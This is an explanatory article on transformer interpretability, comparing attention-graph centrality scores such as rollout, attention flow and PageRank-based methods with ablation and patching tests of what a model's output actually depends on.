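# Whether graph centrality over attention shows what a model relies on

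## Attention graphs, centrality and what it means to rely on something

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At many points in its computation, a transformer blends information from several tokens into one. Attention weights are the shares that go into each blend. They are easy to extract from a running model, and they look like a record of which tokens the model drew on. Together they form a graph, so researchers have ranked tokens with the centrality scores that network scientists use to find important people, airports or proteins. A high rank does not by itself show that the model's output depends on the token.

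The verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular, because the subject is "key". But "cabinets" is plural and closer to the verb, so it could mislead a model that has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer on this task, and it answered correctly 96 percent of the time. To find out which noun the model used, one can look at where the large attention weights fall, or change a noun and run the model again. If changing "key" to "keys" makes the answer plural, and changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" leaves it the same, then the model relied on "key", wherever the large attention weights fell.

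### The parts of a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in Abnar and Zuidema's model). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes everything that follows as addition to that vector. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer in turn reads the residual streams and adds something to each of them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final sum into a score for every possible answer, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

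A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part that moves information from one position to another. Several attention heads work side by side in each layer (eight in the verb model, which has six layers). A head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector, the content that the head copies from position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head obtains $v_j$ by multiplying the residual stream at $j$ by a matrix fixed in training. It obtains the weights separately, by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$ (no relation to the key of the cabinets) and rescaling the results so that they are positive and sum to 1. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: in models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on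 earlier positions.

Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone do not determine how much a token contributes, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose a head gives "cabinets" a weight of 0.6 and "key" a weight of 0.2, but the value vector at "cabinets" has length 0.1 and the one at "key" has length 2. The head then adds a vector of length 0.06 from "cabinets" and one of length 0.4 from "key".

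The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It applies a nonlinear function to the running sum and adds the result back. This can amplify or cancel what attention has just added, and attention weights don't show which happened.

### From weights to a graph

An attention graph has a node for every token position at every layer and an edge from each node to the nodes it attends to in the layer below. Each edge is labelled with its attention weight. The verb model has six token positions, five for the words and one for an extra token, and it computes its answer from the extra token's final vector. Its graph has one row of nodes for the input and one for each of the six layers, for a total of 42 nodes and 216 edges.

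Abnar and Zuidema made two further choices that many later users have to make in some form. They averaged the eight heads so that each edge has a single number. They also allowed for the residual stream, which carries a position's old content forward whatever the position attends to. To do this, they used $0.5W + 0.5I$, where $W$ is the table of attention weights in a layer and $I$ is the identity matrix (each position attending wholly to itself). This gives the old and new content equal weight, whatever the actual sizes of the two vectors.

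Their model had no causal mask. With six positions, a causal mask leaves only 21 of the 36 edges between two layers. The first position can receive attention from all six positions, while the last can receive it only from itself. Even if every position spread its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to, the first would receive a total weight of 2.45 and the last 0.17. Abnar and Zuidema warn that their own scores will favour early tokens in masked models for this reason, and they advise correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

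### Centrality and its assumptions

A centrality is any rule that assigns each node a number for its structural importance. Shvydun (2025) catalogues more than 400 such rules in *Zoo of Centralities* and calls defining centrality an ill-posed problem, because importance depends on the network and on the process that runs over it. Four families of centralities matter for attention.

| Family | What gives a node a high score | Movement that the score implies |
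|---|---|---|
| Degree | Much total weight on its incoming edges | A single step |
| Recursive (eigenvector, Katz, PageRank) | Incoming weight from nodes that themselves score high | Long walks, which PageRank makes random |
| Flow | Large capacity on the routes that reach it or cross it | Many routes at once, like water in pipes |
| Shortest path (betweenness) | A place on many shortest routes between other nodes | The most direct route only |

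The families of centrality measures can rank nodes differently even on small graphs. In the Krackhardt kite, a textbook example shown in *Centralities in complex networks* (Bovet and Makse, 2021), one node has the most connections, another has the highest betweenness, and two others are closest on average to the rest. Bovet and Makse also note that eigenvector centrality gives every node a score of zero in a directed graph without cycles. This rules out its plain form for attention graphs, which have no cycles because every edge leads one layer down. Katz centrality avoids the problem by adding a constant to each node's score, and PageRank by letting its random walker jump between nodes without following an edge.

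The third column of the table comes from Borgatti's (2005) argument in *Centrality and network flow* that every centrality formula implicitly assumes a way that something moves through a network. It may keep to shortest paths or wander and return. It may move like a parcel, which leaves one place when it reaches the next, or like a rumour, which stays behind as it spreads. Borgatti treats a node's score as an expected value under these assumptions, such as how often traffic will reach the node. His simulations showed that formulas give the wrong answer when traffic moves in some other way, and he judged the most common measures unsuitable for most of the flows that researchers care about.

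Data on real traffic support his point, at least for individual nodes. Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, used records of a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible, which is close to the traffic betweenness assumes. Yet of five players who went from "Train" to "Apple", which are three links apart, none found a shortest route, and all five passed through "Food", which is not on any shortest route. Across four datasets of this kind, the overall rankings held up fairly well when Bockholt and Zweig replaced the assumed traffic with real traffic. But individual nodes moved a long way, including some near the top, which is where people look when they use a ranking as an explanation.

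Information flow in a transformer doesn't fit neatly into any of the four families. Attention copies content and leaves the original in place, so it resembles the rumour more than the parcel, and it uses every available route at once. But the copies are vectors, and equal and opposite vectors cancel when a layer adds them. Attention weights are never negative, so a score that only adds them up, or treats them as capacities, can give two such routes twice the influence of one even though their combined effect is zero.

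### Reliance

If a centrality score is a forecast, something has to serve as the outcome. Here the outcome is reliance: how much the model's output changes when someone removes or replaces a token, a component or a connection. For a token, Ferrando and colleagues write it as the difference between two probabilities,

$$f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i}),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the probability of answer $w$ on the full input and $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. Abnar and Zuidema measured it by putting an "unknown word" placeholder in each position in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct answer moved. Faithfulness is the agreement between an importance score and measurements of this sort.

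An example from Abnar and Zuidema shows why centrality and reliance need separate names. The input was a fragment with the subject "article" and, closer to the missing verb, the plural noun "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" changed the prediction to a plural one. Both of the graph scores that Abnar and Zuidema propose, attention rollout and attention flow, ranked both nouns high. A reader could not have told from the scores alone which noun determined the prediction.

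A centrality score is computed from a single undisturbed run of the model, but testing whether the model relies on something takes at least two runs, one of them disturbed. Some centrality measures delete a node from the graph and recompute a property of the graph, such as how well connected it is, but they don't rerun the model. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the same distinction between observing a pattern and intervening on it, and they trace how research on attention moved from observation to intervention.

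Redundancy makes reliance hard to measure. When two components do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a great deal, so a small effect from removing one component does not prove that it is unused. The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the removed component.

### The debate of 2019

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output began with models simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, or the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in the input, and the change in output after deleting the word. Agreement was weak. For deletion, the average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation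 that runs from -1 to 1, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their datasets. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately, agreement with the gradient on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the weak agreement, since it mixes all the words together before attention weighs them.

In a second experiment, they altered only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often barely changed the output. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. In hospital notes of diabetic patients, however, changing the weights did change the output, probably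 because a few telling words determine the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) came closer to testing reliance. They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, which supports attention as a measure of importance. But in models that weigh whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of documents, even though most documents had few sentences. They then removed items one after another, in order of either attention or gradients, until the decision flipped. In every model that mixed words before weighing them, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without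 such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations and attacked the substitute weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that developed alongside everything else, they argued, and Jain and Wallace, who invented weights afresh for each text, had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Besides, a second explanation does not make the first one false. They ran four tests:

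- They fixed the weights to be equal everywhere. On two news datasets accuracy hardly fell, so attention had little to explain there in the first place.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. On one class of the diabetes data it varied so much that the substitute weights looked less remarkable.
- They trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not stray as far as Jain and Wallace's had.
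- They gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 (on the F1 measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from one of the models trained to differ.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one. They conceded a good deal on faithfulness, and their most favourable result does not overturn those concessions. It showed that the original weights help a second network, so the weights pick out words useful for the task, but the first network's output may not have depended on those words. Jain and Wallace's substitute weights leave a similar gap, because they test whether the output depends on the weights. The output can stay the same when the weights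 change and still depend heavily on a word whose content the recurrent network has already spread across all positions. The deletion experiments test reliance most directly, and they found that it is connected to attention weights, but only loosely.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the 2019 exchange relied mainly on experiments. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal arguments against attention and report that a reduced version of the weights, which they call efficient attention, plays a causal role in tasks that need context.

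None of the three 2019 papers tested a transformer, and Serrano and Smith left open whether multi-headed attention would behave differently. The mixing of information between positions that caused problems in the recurrent models also happens in transformers, at each layer. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb model, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer, where every position may have carried much the same information. They therefore traced the weights back through all the layers to the input words, which requires a score computed over the whole graph.

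## How attention rollout, attention flow and PageRank score tokens

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two scores, attention rollout and attention flow, that combine the attention weights of all the layers. Scores based on PageRank instead use a random walk over the weights. Some later scores use gradients or value vectors in addition to attention weights.

To compare the scores, suppose a two-layer model processes three tokens, c, a and b, and computes its answer from the final vector at c. The table shows its attention weights, averaged over the heads, with weights too small to matter written as zero.

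| Position that attends | Weight on c | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, layer 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| a, layer 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b, layer 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| c, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The table omits the layer 2 rows for a and b because they don't affect the answer. In layer 2, c attends to b three times as strongly as to a. But b attended to a with a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, so some of what c copies from b came from a.

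### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a position's information that comes from a position in the layer below. It needs only the attention weights from one run:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W$ per layer.
2. Replace each $W$ with $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$ to allow for the residual stream.
3. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers, with the last layer on the left: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.
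4. Take the row of $R$ for the output position. Its entries are the scores of the input tokens, and they sum to 1.

The halves in step 2 come from a simplified picture of a layer, in which attention adds $WV$ to the existing vectors $V$. The result is $(W + I)V$. Each row of $W + I$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2. In the example, with rows and columns in the order c, a, b, the layer 1 matrix and the layer 2 row for c become

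$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2[\text{c}] = (0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3).$$

Multiplying them adds up every route from c at the top to a token at the bottom, and each route counts for the product of its weights. There are three routes to each token, which pass through c, a or b in the middle:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{c:}\quad & 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.36 \\
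\text{a:}\quad & 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.33 \\
\text{b:}\quad & 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.31
\end{aligned}$$

Token a now ranks slightly above b. Token c comes first, but only because of step 2. Multiplying the raw weights without that step gives scores of 0.52 for a, 0.44 for b and 0.04 for c. In this example, a stays ahead of b whatever share the residual stream gets, but c can come first or last depending on that share.

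Abnar and Zuidema estimate that attention rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. This is correct for a single output position, which requires carrying only one row down through the layers. Multiplying the full matrices takes on the order of $dn^3$ steps. They also describe a version for studying one head, which uses that head's weights in its own layer and combines the heads in all the layers below, because those layers have already mixed their heads' outputs.

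Rollout leaves out most of what a layer does. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the omitted parts as the matrices that produce and transform the value vectors, the normalization steps that rescale each vector, and the feed-forward networks. The paper therefore uses rollout to describe how attention spreads information, not as a causal explanation.

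They also found that rollout loses detail with depth. They trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement, and compared the rows of $R$. They measured difference as half the summed absolute gap between the two least similar rows, which is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no overlap. This difference fell from 0.17 in models with 3 layers to 0.0008 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20. In the deeper models, every position's row of scores is nearly the same, so rollout cannot show that two positions draw on different tokens.

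Step 2 can produce this pattern without training. If every position spread its attention evenly, the difference between rows would halve at each layer, reaching 0.125 after 3 layers, 0.0005 after 11 and 0.000001 after 20, close to the measured values. Biccari and colleagues likewise warn that similar rows are not evidence of learning. Training did change the row that all the rows converge to, which was nearly even in untrained models and clearly less even in trained ones.

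### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph, with the same allowance for the residual stream, but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A flow assigns an amount to every edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and every node between the start and the end passes on exactly what it receives. The score of an input token is the largest total flow that can reach it from the output position. Standard algorithms find this maximum by repeatedly choosing a route with spare capacity and sending as much along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, until no route is left. They can also redirect earlier flow to make room for more.

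In the example, the three routes to a token share no edges, so the maximum is the sum of their narrowest points:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{c:}\quad & \min(0.6, 0.6) + \min(0.1, 0) + \min(0.3, 0) = 0.6 \\
\text{a:}\quad & \min(0.6, 0.3) + \min(0.1, 0.9) + \min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.6 \\
\text{b:}\quad & \min(0.6, 0.1) + \min(0.1, 0.1) + \min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

In deeper graphs, routes share edges, so adding up the smallest capacity on each route can assign a shared edge more flow than its capacity allows. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

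| Score for the example | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rollout without the residual stream | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Rollout | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Flow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The flow scores sum to 1.7 because the method computes each one separately, with the full capacity of every connection available. Each score is the most that could reach that token, while rollout divides a fixed total among the tokens. Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow therefore gives high scores to a group of tokens and rollout picks out fewer. They preferred flow because they saw no benefit in rollout's strictness when the underlying assumptions are so rough.

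Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. The number of steps grows as $d^2n^4$, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16, compared with 4 for rollout from one position. For 6 layers and 1,000 tokens, the two formulas give 36 trillion steps for flow and 6 million for rollout.

### Flow to all tokens at once

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical defence of attention flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. It credits each player with the amount they add on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the players could join. No other rule satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values if the players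 are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They also proved that raw attention weights, rollout scores and the effects of removing one token at a time are not Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof computes the flow once, for the whole graph. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one token removes the flow that passes through it and leaves the rest unchanged. Each token therefore adds the same amount to any set of other tokens, and that amount is its Shapley value. The same reasoning would work for any fixed list of token scores if the payoff of a set were the sum of its scores. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends attention flow to models that generate text, proves a similar result and calls the correspondence trivial. The payoff is an amount of flow in the attention graph, and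 calculating it does not involve rerunning the model without the token. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether the prediction is correct, though they take it to reflect the model's confidence.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) points out that the proof also has a gap. A maximum flow has a unique size, but it can sometimes be divided among the tokens in more than one way. In the example, c can send out at most 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0. A single flow of 1.0 to all three input tokens can deliver 0.6 to c, 0.3 to a and 0.1 to b. It can also deliver 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each token comes first in one of these three divisions, so the ranking depends on which one the algorithm finds. Abnar and Zuidema's scores avoid this problem because they compute a separate maximum flow for each token and use only its size.

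The ambiguity is common in practice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built each graph twice, once with edges pointing up and once with edges pointing down. The total flow was always the same, but the tokens' shares of it differed for every sentence they tried.

Their own method, Generalized Attention Flow, gets rid of the ambiguity. It adds an artificial source connected to every position in the top layer and an artificial target connected to every input token, and it scores each token by the flow that passes through it. To make the answer unique, it minimizes

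$$-F - \mu \sum_{e} \big[ \log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e) \big],$$

where $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is the edge's capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The bracketed part is a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full. The solution therefore uses every edge partly, and only one flow achieves the minimum. The smaller $\mu$ is, the closer the total comes to the true maximum. With a unique flow, the Shapley argument goes through, although the payoff is still flow and not the model's output.

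Generalized Attention Flow also drops the identity matrix, so its graph has no edges for the residual stream. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht say the main limitation is running time, since the optimization is slower on longer texts and hard to run in parallel.

### A random walk on one attention matrix

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) applies PageRank's idea to a single attention matrix $W$ with entries $a_{ij}$. The entries are never negative and each row sums to 1, so $a_{ij}$ can be read as the probability that a walker at token $i$ moves to token $j$. The paper's score, TokenRank, is the share of time the walker spends at each token in the long run. Starting with equal shares for all tokens and repeatedly multiplying by $W$ until the shares stop changing gives these scores as the stationary vector $\pi$, for which $\pi W = \pi$.

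With the example's layer 1 matrix, the first multiplication gives 0.60 for a, 0.33 for b and 0.07 for c. Each value is the average attention weight that the token receives, which researchers often use as a score on its own. Further multiplications reduce c's score to 0, because no other token attends to it. The scores of a and b settle at 0.67 and 0.33, where the amount moving from a to b (0.2 × 0.67) equals the amount moving from b to a (0.4 × 0.33).

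Some matrices have no unique stationary vector, for instance when the walker can get trapped in either of two separate groups of tokens. Erel and colleagues then use the remedy from PageRank. With probability $\alpha$ the walker follows the matrix, and otherwise it jumps to a random token:

$$P' = \alpha W + (1 - \alpha)\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is a matrix of ones. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the scores in the example become 0.06, 0.61 and 0.33.

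The choice of whether to include the residual stream decided c's rank in rollout, but it does not affect TokenRank. Erel and colleagues show that averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix leaves the stationary vector unchanged, since it only makes the walker stay put more often. With random jumps, this no longer holds exactly. A reversed version, which follows attention from a token back to those that attend to it, finds "hubs" that attend to many important tokens. In images, these hubs tend to lie in the background.

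Erel and colleagues also use this framework to weight the heads instead of averaging them equally. They give a head more weight when the second-largest eigenvalue of its attention matrix is higher, on the hypothesis that such heads carry more information. A higher eigenvalue means that the walk settles more slowly because groups of tokens attend mostly to one another, as patches of the same object do. For one head of an image model, the eigenvalue was 0.44 on a real picture and 0.16 on random pixels.

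A transformer applies each attention matrix only once. The next layer has its own weights, so a walker's second step through the same matrix does not correspond to anything the model computes. Erel and colleagues say that attention models only direct relationships. They present TokenRank as a way to study individual matrices, and distinguish it from methods that explain a model's output in terms of its input.

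This work used image models, in which every patch can attend to every other. With a causal mask, the score would be nearly useless without random jumps, because the first token can attend only to itself. The walker would eventually reach that token and never leave, so the first token would get a score of 1 and all the others 0, whatever the text.

### PageRank on all the layers

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, run PageRank on a graph of the whole model:

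1. Create a node for each token at the input and after each layer.
2. Connect each pair of neighbouring levels with edges in both directions, using the same weight each way.
3. Divide the weights on each node's outgoing edges by their sum to turn them into probabilities.
4. Run PageRank with $\alpha = 0.85$ and jumps that are equally likely to land on any node.
5. Rescale the results to get the tokens' scores.

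As in Generalized Attention Flow, no identity matrix represents the residual stream. Azarkhalili and colleagues argue that the walk captures indirect influence because it can combine paths of any length. But information in a transformer moves only upwards, while the two-way edges let the walker turn back at any level.

The two-way edges also have a mathematical consequence. Since each edge has the same weight in both directions, the graph is effectively undirected. On a connected undirected graph, a walker who never jumps spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. With plain attention weights, that total for an input token is the attention it receives in layer 1: in the example, 0.2 for c, 1.8 for a and 1.0 for b. Nothing in layer 2 can change these proportions, so later layers affect the relative scores of the input tokens only through the random jumps, which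 make up 15 percent of the steps. (This follows the description in the paper's text. Its pseudocode enters each matrix the other way round, and without jumps that version would give all input tokens the same score.)

The jumps also keep the scores stable. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a small change to the matrix can alter the scores by at most about 12 times the size of that change. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the limit would be 199 times. The calculation usually needs 10 to 50 rounds, and the amount of computation grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of tokens. On a set of short film reviews, the attention version took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 for rollout.

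Azarkhalili and colleagues restrict PR-XAI to models without a causal mask. With a mask, they expect later tokens to collect too much importance, whereas Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favour early tokens. The warnings differ because rollout and flow trace attention from a position back to its sources, towards the start of the text, while PR-XAI follows information from its source to the positions that use it, towards the end.

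### What gradients add

Both Generalized Attention Flow and PR-XAI come in three variants, which differ only in the edge weights:

| Edge weight, averaged over heads | Flow variant | PageRank variant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention $A$ | AF | PR-A |
| Positive part of the gradient $\nabla A$ | GF | PR-G |
| Positive part of the product $A \odot \nabla A$ | AGF | PR-AG |

Here $\nabla A = \partial y / \partial A$ is the gradient of the model's output $y$ (for example, its score for "positive review") with respect to the attention weights. Each entry measures how fast $y$ changes as that weight increases. The symbol $\odot$ means each weight is multiplied by its own gradient.

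A score that uses attention alone is the same for every possible answer. If a model sorts news articles into four topics, rollout gives each token one score for all four, so it cannot distinguish the words that favour "sport" from those that favour "business". A gradient is specific to one answer, and the software computes it by working backwards from the output through every intervening step, including the value vectors, feed-forward networks and later layers that rollout omits.

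Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient approximates the effect of ablating that connection. If the weight is 0.3 and its gradient is 2, setting the weight to zero should lower the output by about 0.6, as long as the output changes roughly linearly with the weight. PR-AG and AGF apply a graph algorithm to these estimates, so they can predict reliance well even if the graph algorithm adds nothing. Showing that centrality helps would require comparing them with the same gradients without the graph algorithm, or looking at the variants that use attention alone. In both papers, the product variants did better than the attention-only ones when words were removed.

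The gradient variants of both methods replace negative values with zero, because capacities and probabilities cannot be negative. This approximation discards connections that count against the answer. The methods do this before the heads are averaged, so two heads with effects of 0.3 and −0.3 produce an edge weight of 0.15, although their effects cancel. Azarkhalili and colleagues criticize an earlier gradient method for discarding negative values in the same way.

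The gradient for a layer 1 weight already covers every later route from that weight to the output, so a flow or random walk that continues through the layer 2 gradients counts the later part of those routes twice. The resulting scores can still be used to rank tokens, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing one.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compare the variants on the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", which their model classifies as positive. AF spreads its scores almost evenly. GF and AGF pick out "smart" and "cute", which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht count as a success. But the sentence denies that the dog is cute, so a reader might expect "cute" to matter less, or to count against a positive classification. Determining what the word contributed would require a test on the model.

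### Weighting by the value vector

A different repair keeps to what attention copies and uses no gradients. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the attention weight $\alpha$ with the length of the vector that it actually contributes,

$$\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O,$$

where $x$ is the vector at the attended position. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ converts the result into the form that the head adds to the residual stream.

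They tested the difference on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a special separator token after each paragraph, and this token receives large attention weights. But larger weights on the separator tended to multiply shorter vectors, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, so the separator contributed little. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, whose weights were therefore almost unrelated to the lengths of their vectors.

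Rarer words had longer vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector's length, compared with 0.06 with its attention weight. A graph built from raw attention weights therefore doesn't account for the smaller contribution of common words.

Rollout can use these lengths if each row is rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, suppose the vectors c can copy in layer 2 have a length of 2 at c and at a, and 0.5 at b. Multiplying by the weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives contributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27 after rescaling. With layer 1 unchanged, the rollout scores are 0.41 for c, 0.40 for a and 0.20 for b. Token b now scores half as high as a, although it had three times as much raw attention in layer 2.

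A vector's length still doesn't reflect its direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both get high scores. A long vector may also have no effect on the answer.

### Splitting the vectors by token

Two later methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, both from 2022, extend the length-based approach to the residual stream and normalization. According to *LibraGrad* (2024), which compares several such methods, both still produce a separate table of contributions for each layer and need something like rollout to combine the tables. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) notes that GlobEnc only approximates the feed-forward networks, which can lose information.

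*DecompX* (2023) keeps whole vectors instead of using rollout. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and passes each part through the layers. It replaces the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks with a linear approximation so that it can process the parts separately. Finally, it passes the parts at the output position through the classifier, which gives each input token a positive or negative share of every answer's score. Opposite contributions can cancel along the way, as they do in the model.

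*DePass* (2025) does the splitting in a single pass through the model. Its shares add up exactly to the model's score for an answer $y$ before conversion to a probability:

$$\sum_{m} \Delta \text{logit}_{y,m} = \text{logit}_y ,$$

where $m$ runs over the input tokens. The price is memory. With $N$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, each layer needs $N \times N \times d$ numbers instead of $N \times d$. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would take about 4 billion.

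A token's share can differ from the effect of removing it, even when the shares sum exactly. The shares divide up what the model computed on the full text. Removing the token would change how the other positions attend and what their feed-forward networks output, so the remaining shares would change too.

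## How ablation and patching measure reliance

To measure reliance, researchers rerun the model after changing a token in the input, the output of an attention head, a single attention weight, the vector at one position and layer, or the connection between two heads. What they change determines which graph scores the result can test. Each of these methods can make an important part of the model look unimportant.

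### Removing a token

The simplest change is to remove a token from the text. Deleting it shifts the position of every later token, so researchers usually replace it instead, as Abnar and Zuidema did with their placeholder. Edin, Csordás and colleagues used a blank space in *GIM* (2025). In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the vector that represents the token with swapping the token for a related one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

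The replacement affects what the test measures. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum shows how much the answer "Paris" depends on which landmark the sentence names. Replacing it with a blank also removes the information that the sentence names a landmark, and the output may change because of both losses.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that a token has no influence if the output stays the same without it, but this is too strong when a text repeats itself. If an article names the Eiffel Tower twice, the model may still answer "Paris" when either mention is removed on its own, but not when both are removed.

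### Removing a head

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zeros. Kadem and Zheng describe an early study that did this to each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may have adapted to the head's average output, which zero ablation also removes.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found zero ablation noisy, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies within the set. One name occurs twice in every sentence of this kind, so averaging over such sentences would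 have preserved that information. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

A third option, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on a single other text. The model produces that vector on some input, which may not be true of an average.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer on one text and 1 on another, for an average of 2. On the first text, zero ablation lowers the score by 3, mean ablation by 1, and resampling from the second text by 2.

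Ablating a head also changes the input to later heads, and so where they attend. Rollout and attention flow take the attention weights as given, so a closer test of them would hold the weights fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) does this by recording all the attention weights in one run of the model, then imposing them in a second run without the head. The ablation can then affect only the content that later heads copy. In the paper's experiments, which measured how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times, this gave similar results to ordinary ablation. The results would differ for heads whose function is to direct the attention of later heads.

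### Blocking an attention edge

To block the edge from a given position to position $j$ in one head, a researcher can set the edge's weight $a_j$ to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. The head's output then loses $a_j v_j$, the vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues use as a score.

The alternative is to intervene one step earlier, on the raw attention scores that a function called softmax rescales into weights. Setting one score to minus infinity makes its weight zero and raises the other weights in proportion. Serrano and Smith did the equivalent when they zeroed a weight and rescaled the rest. If $o = \sum_k a_k v_k$ is the head's output before the change and $o'$ its output afterwards, then

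$$o' - o = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(o - v_j).$$

The effect of blocking position $j$ depends on how much $v_j$ differs from what the head would output without it. Blocking a position with a large weight has no effect if the other positions supply the same content.

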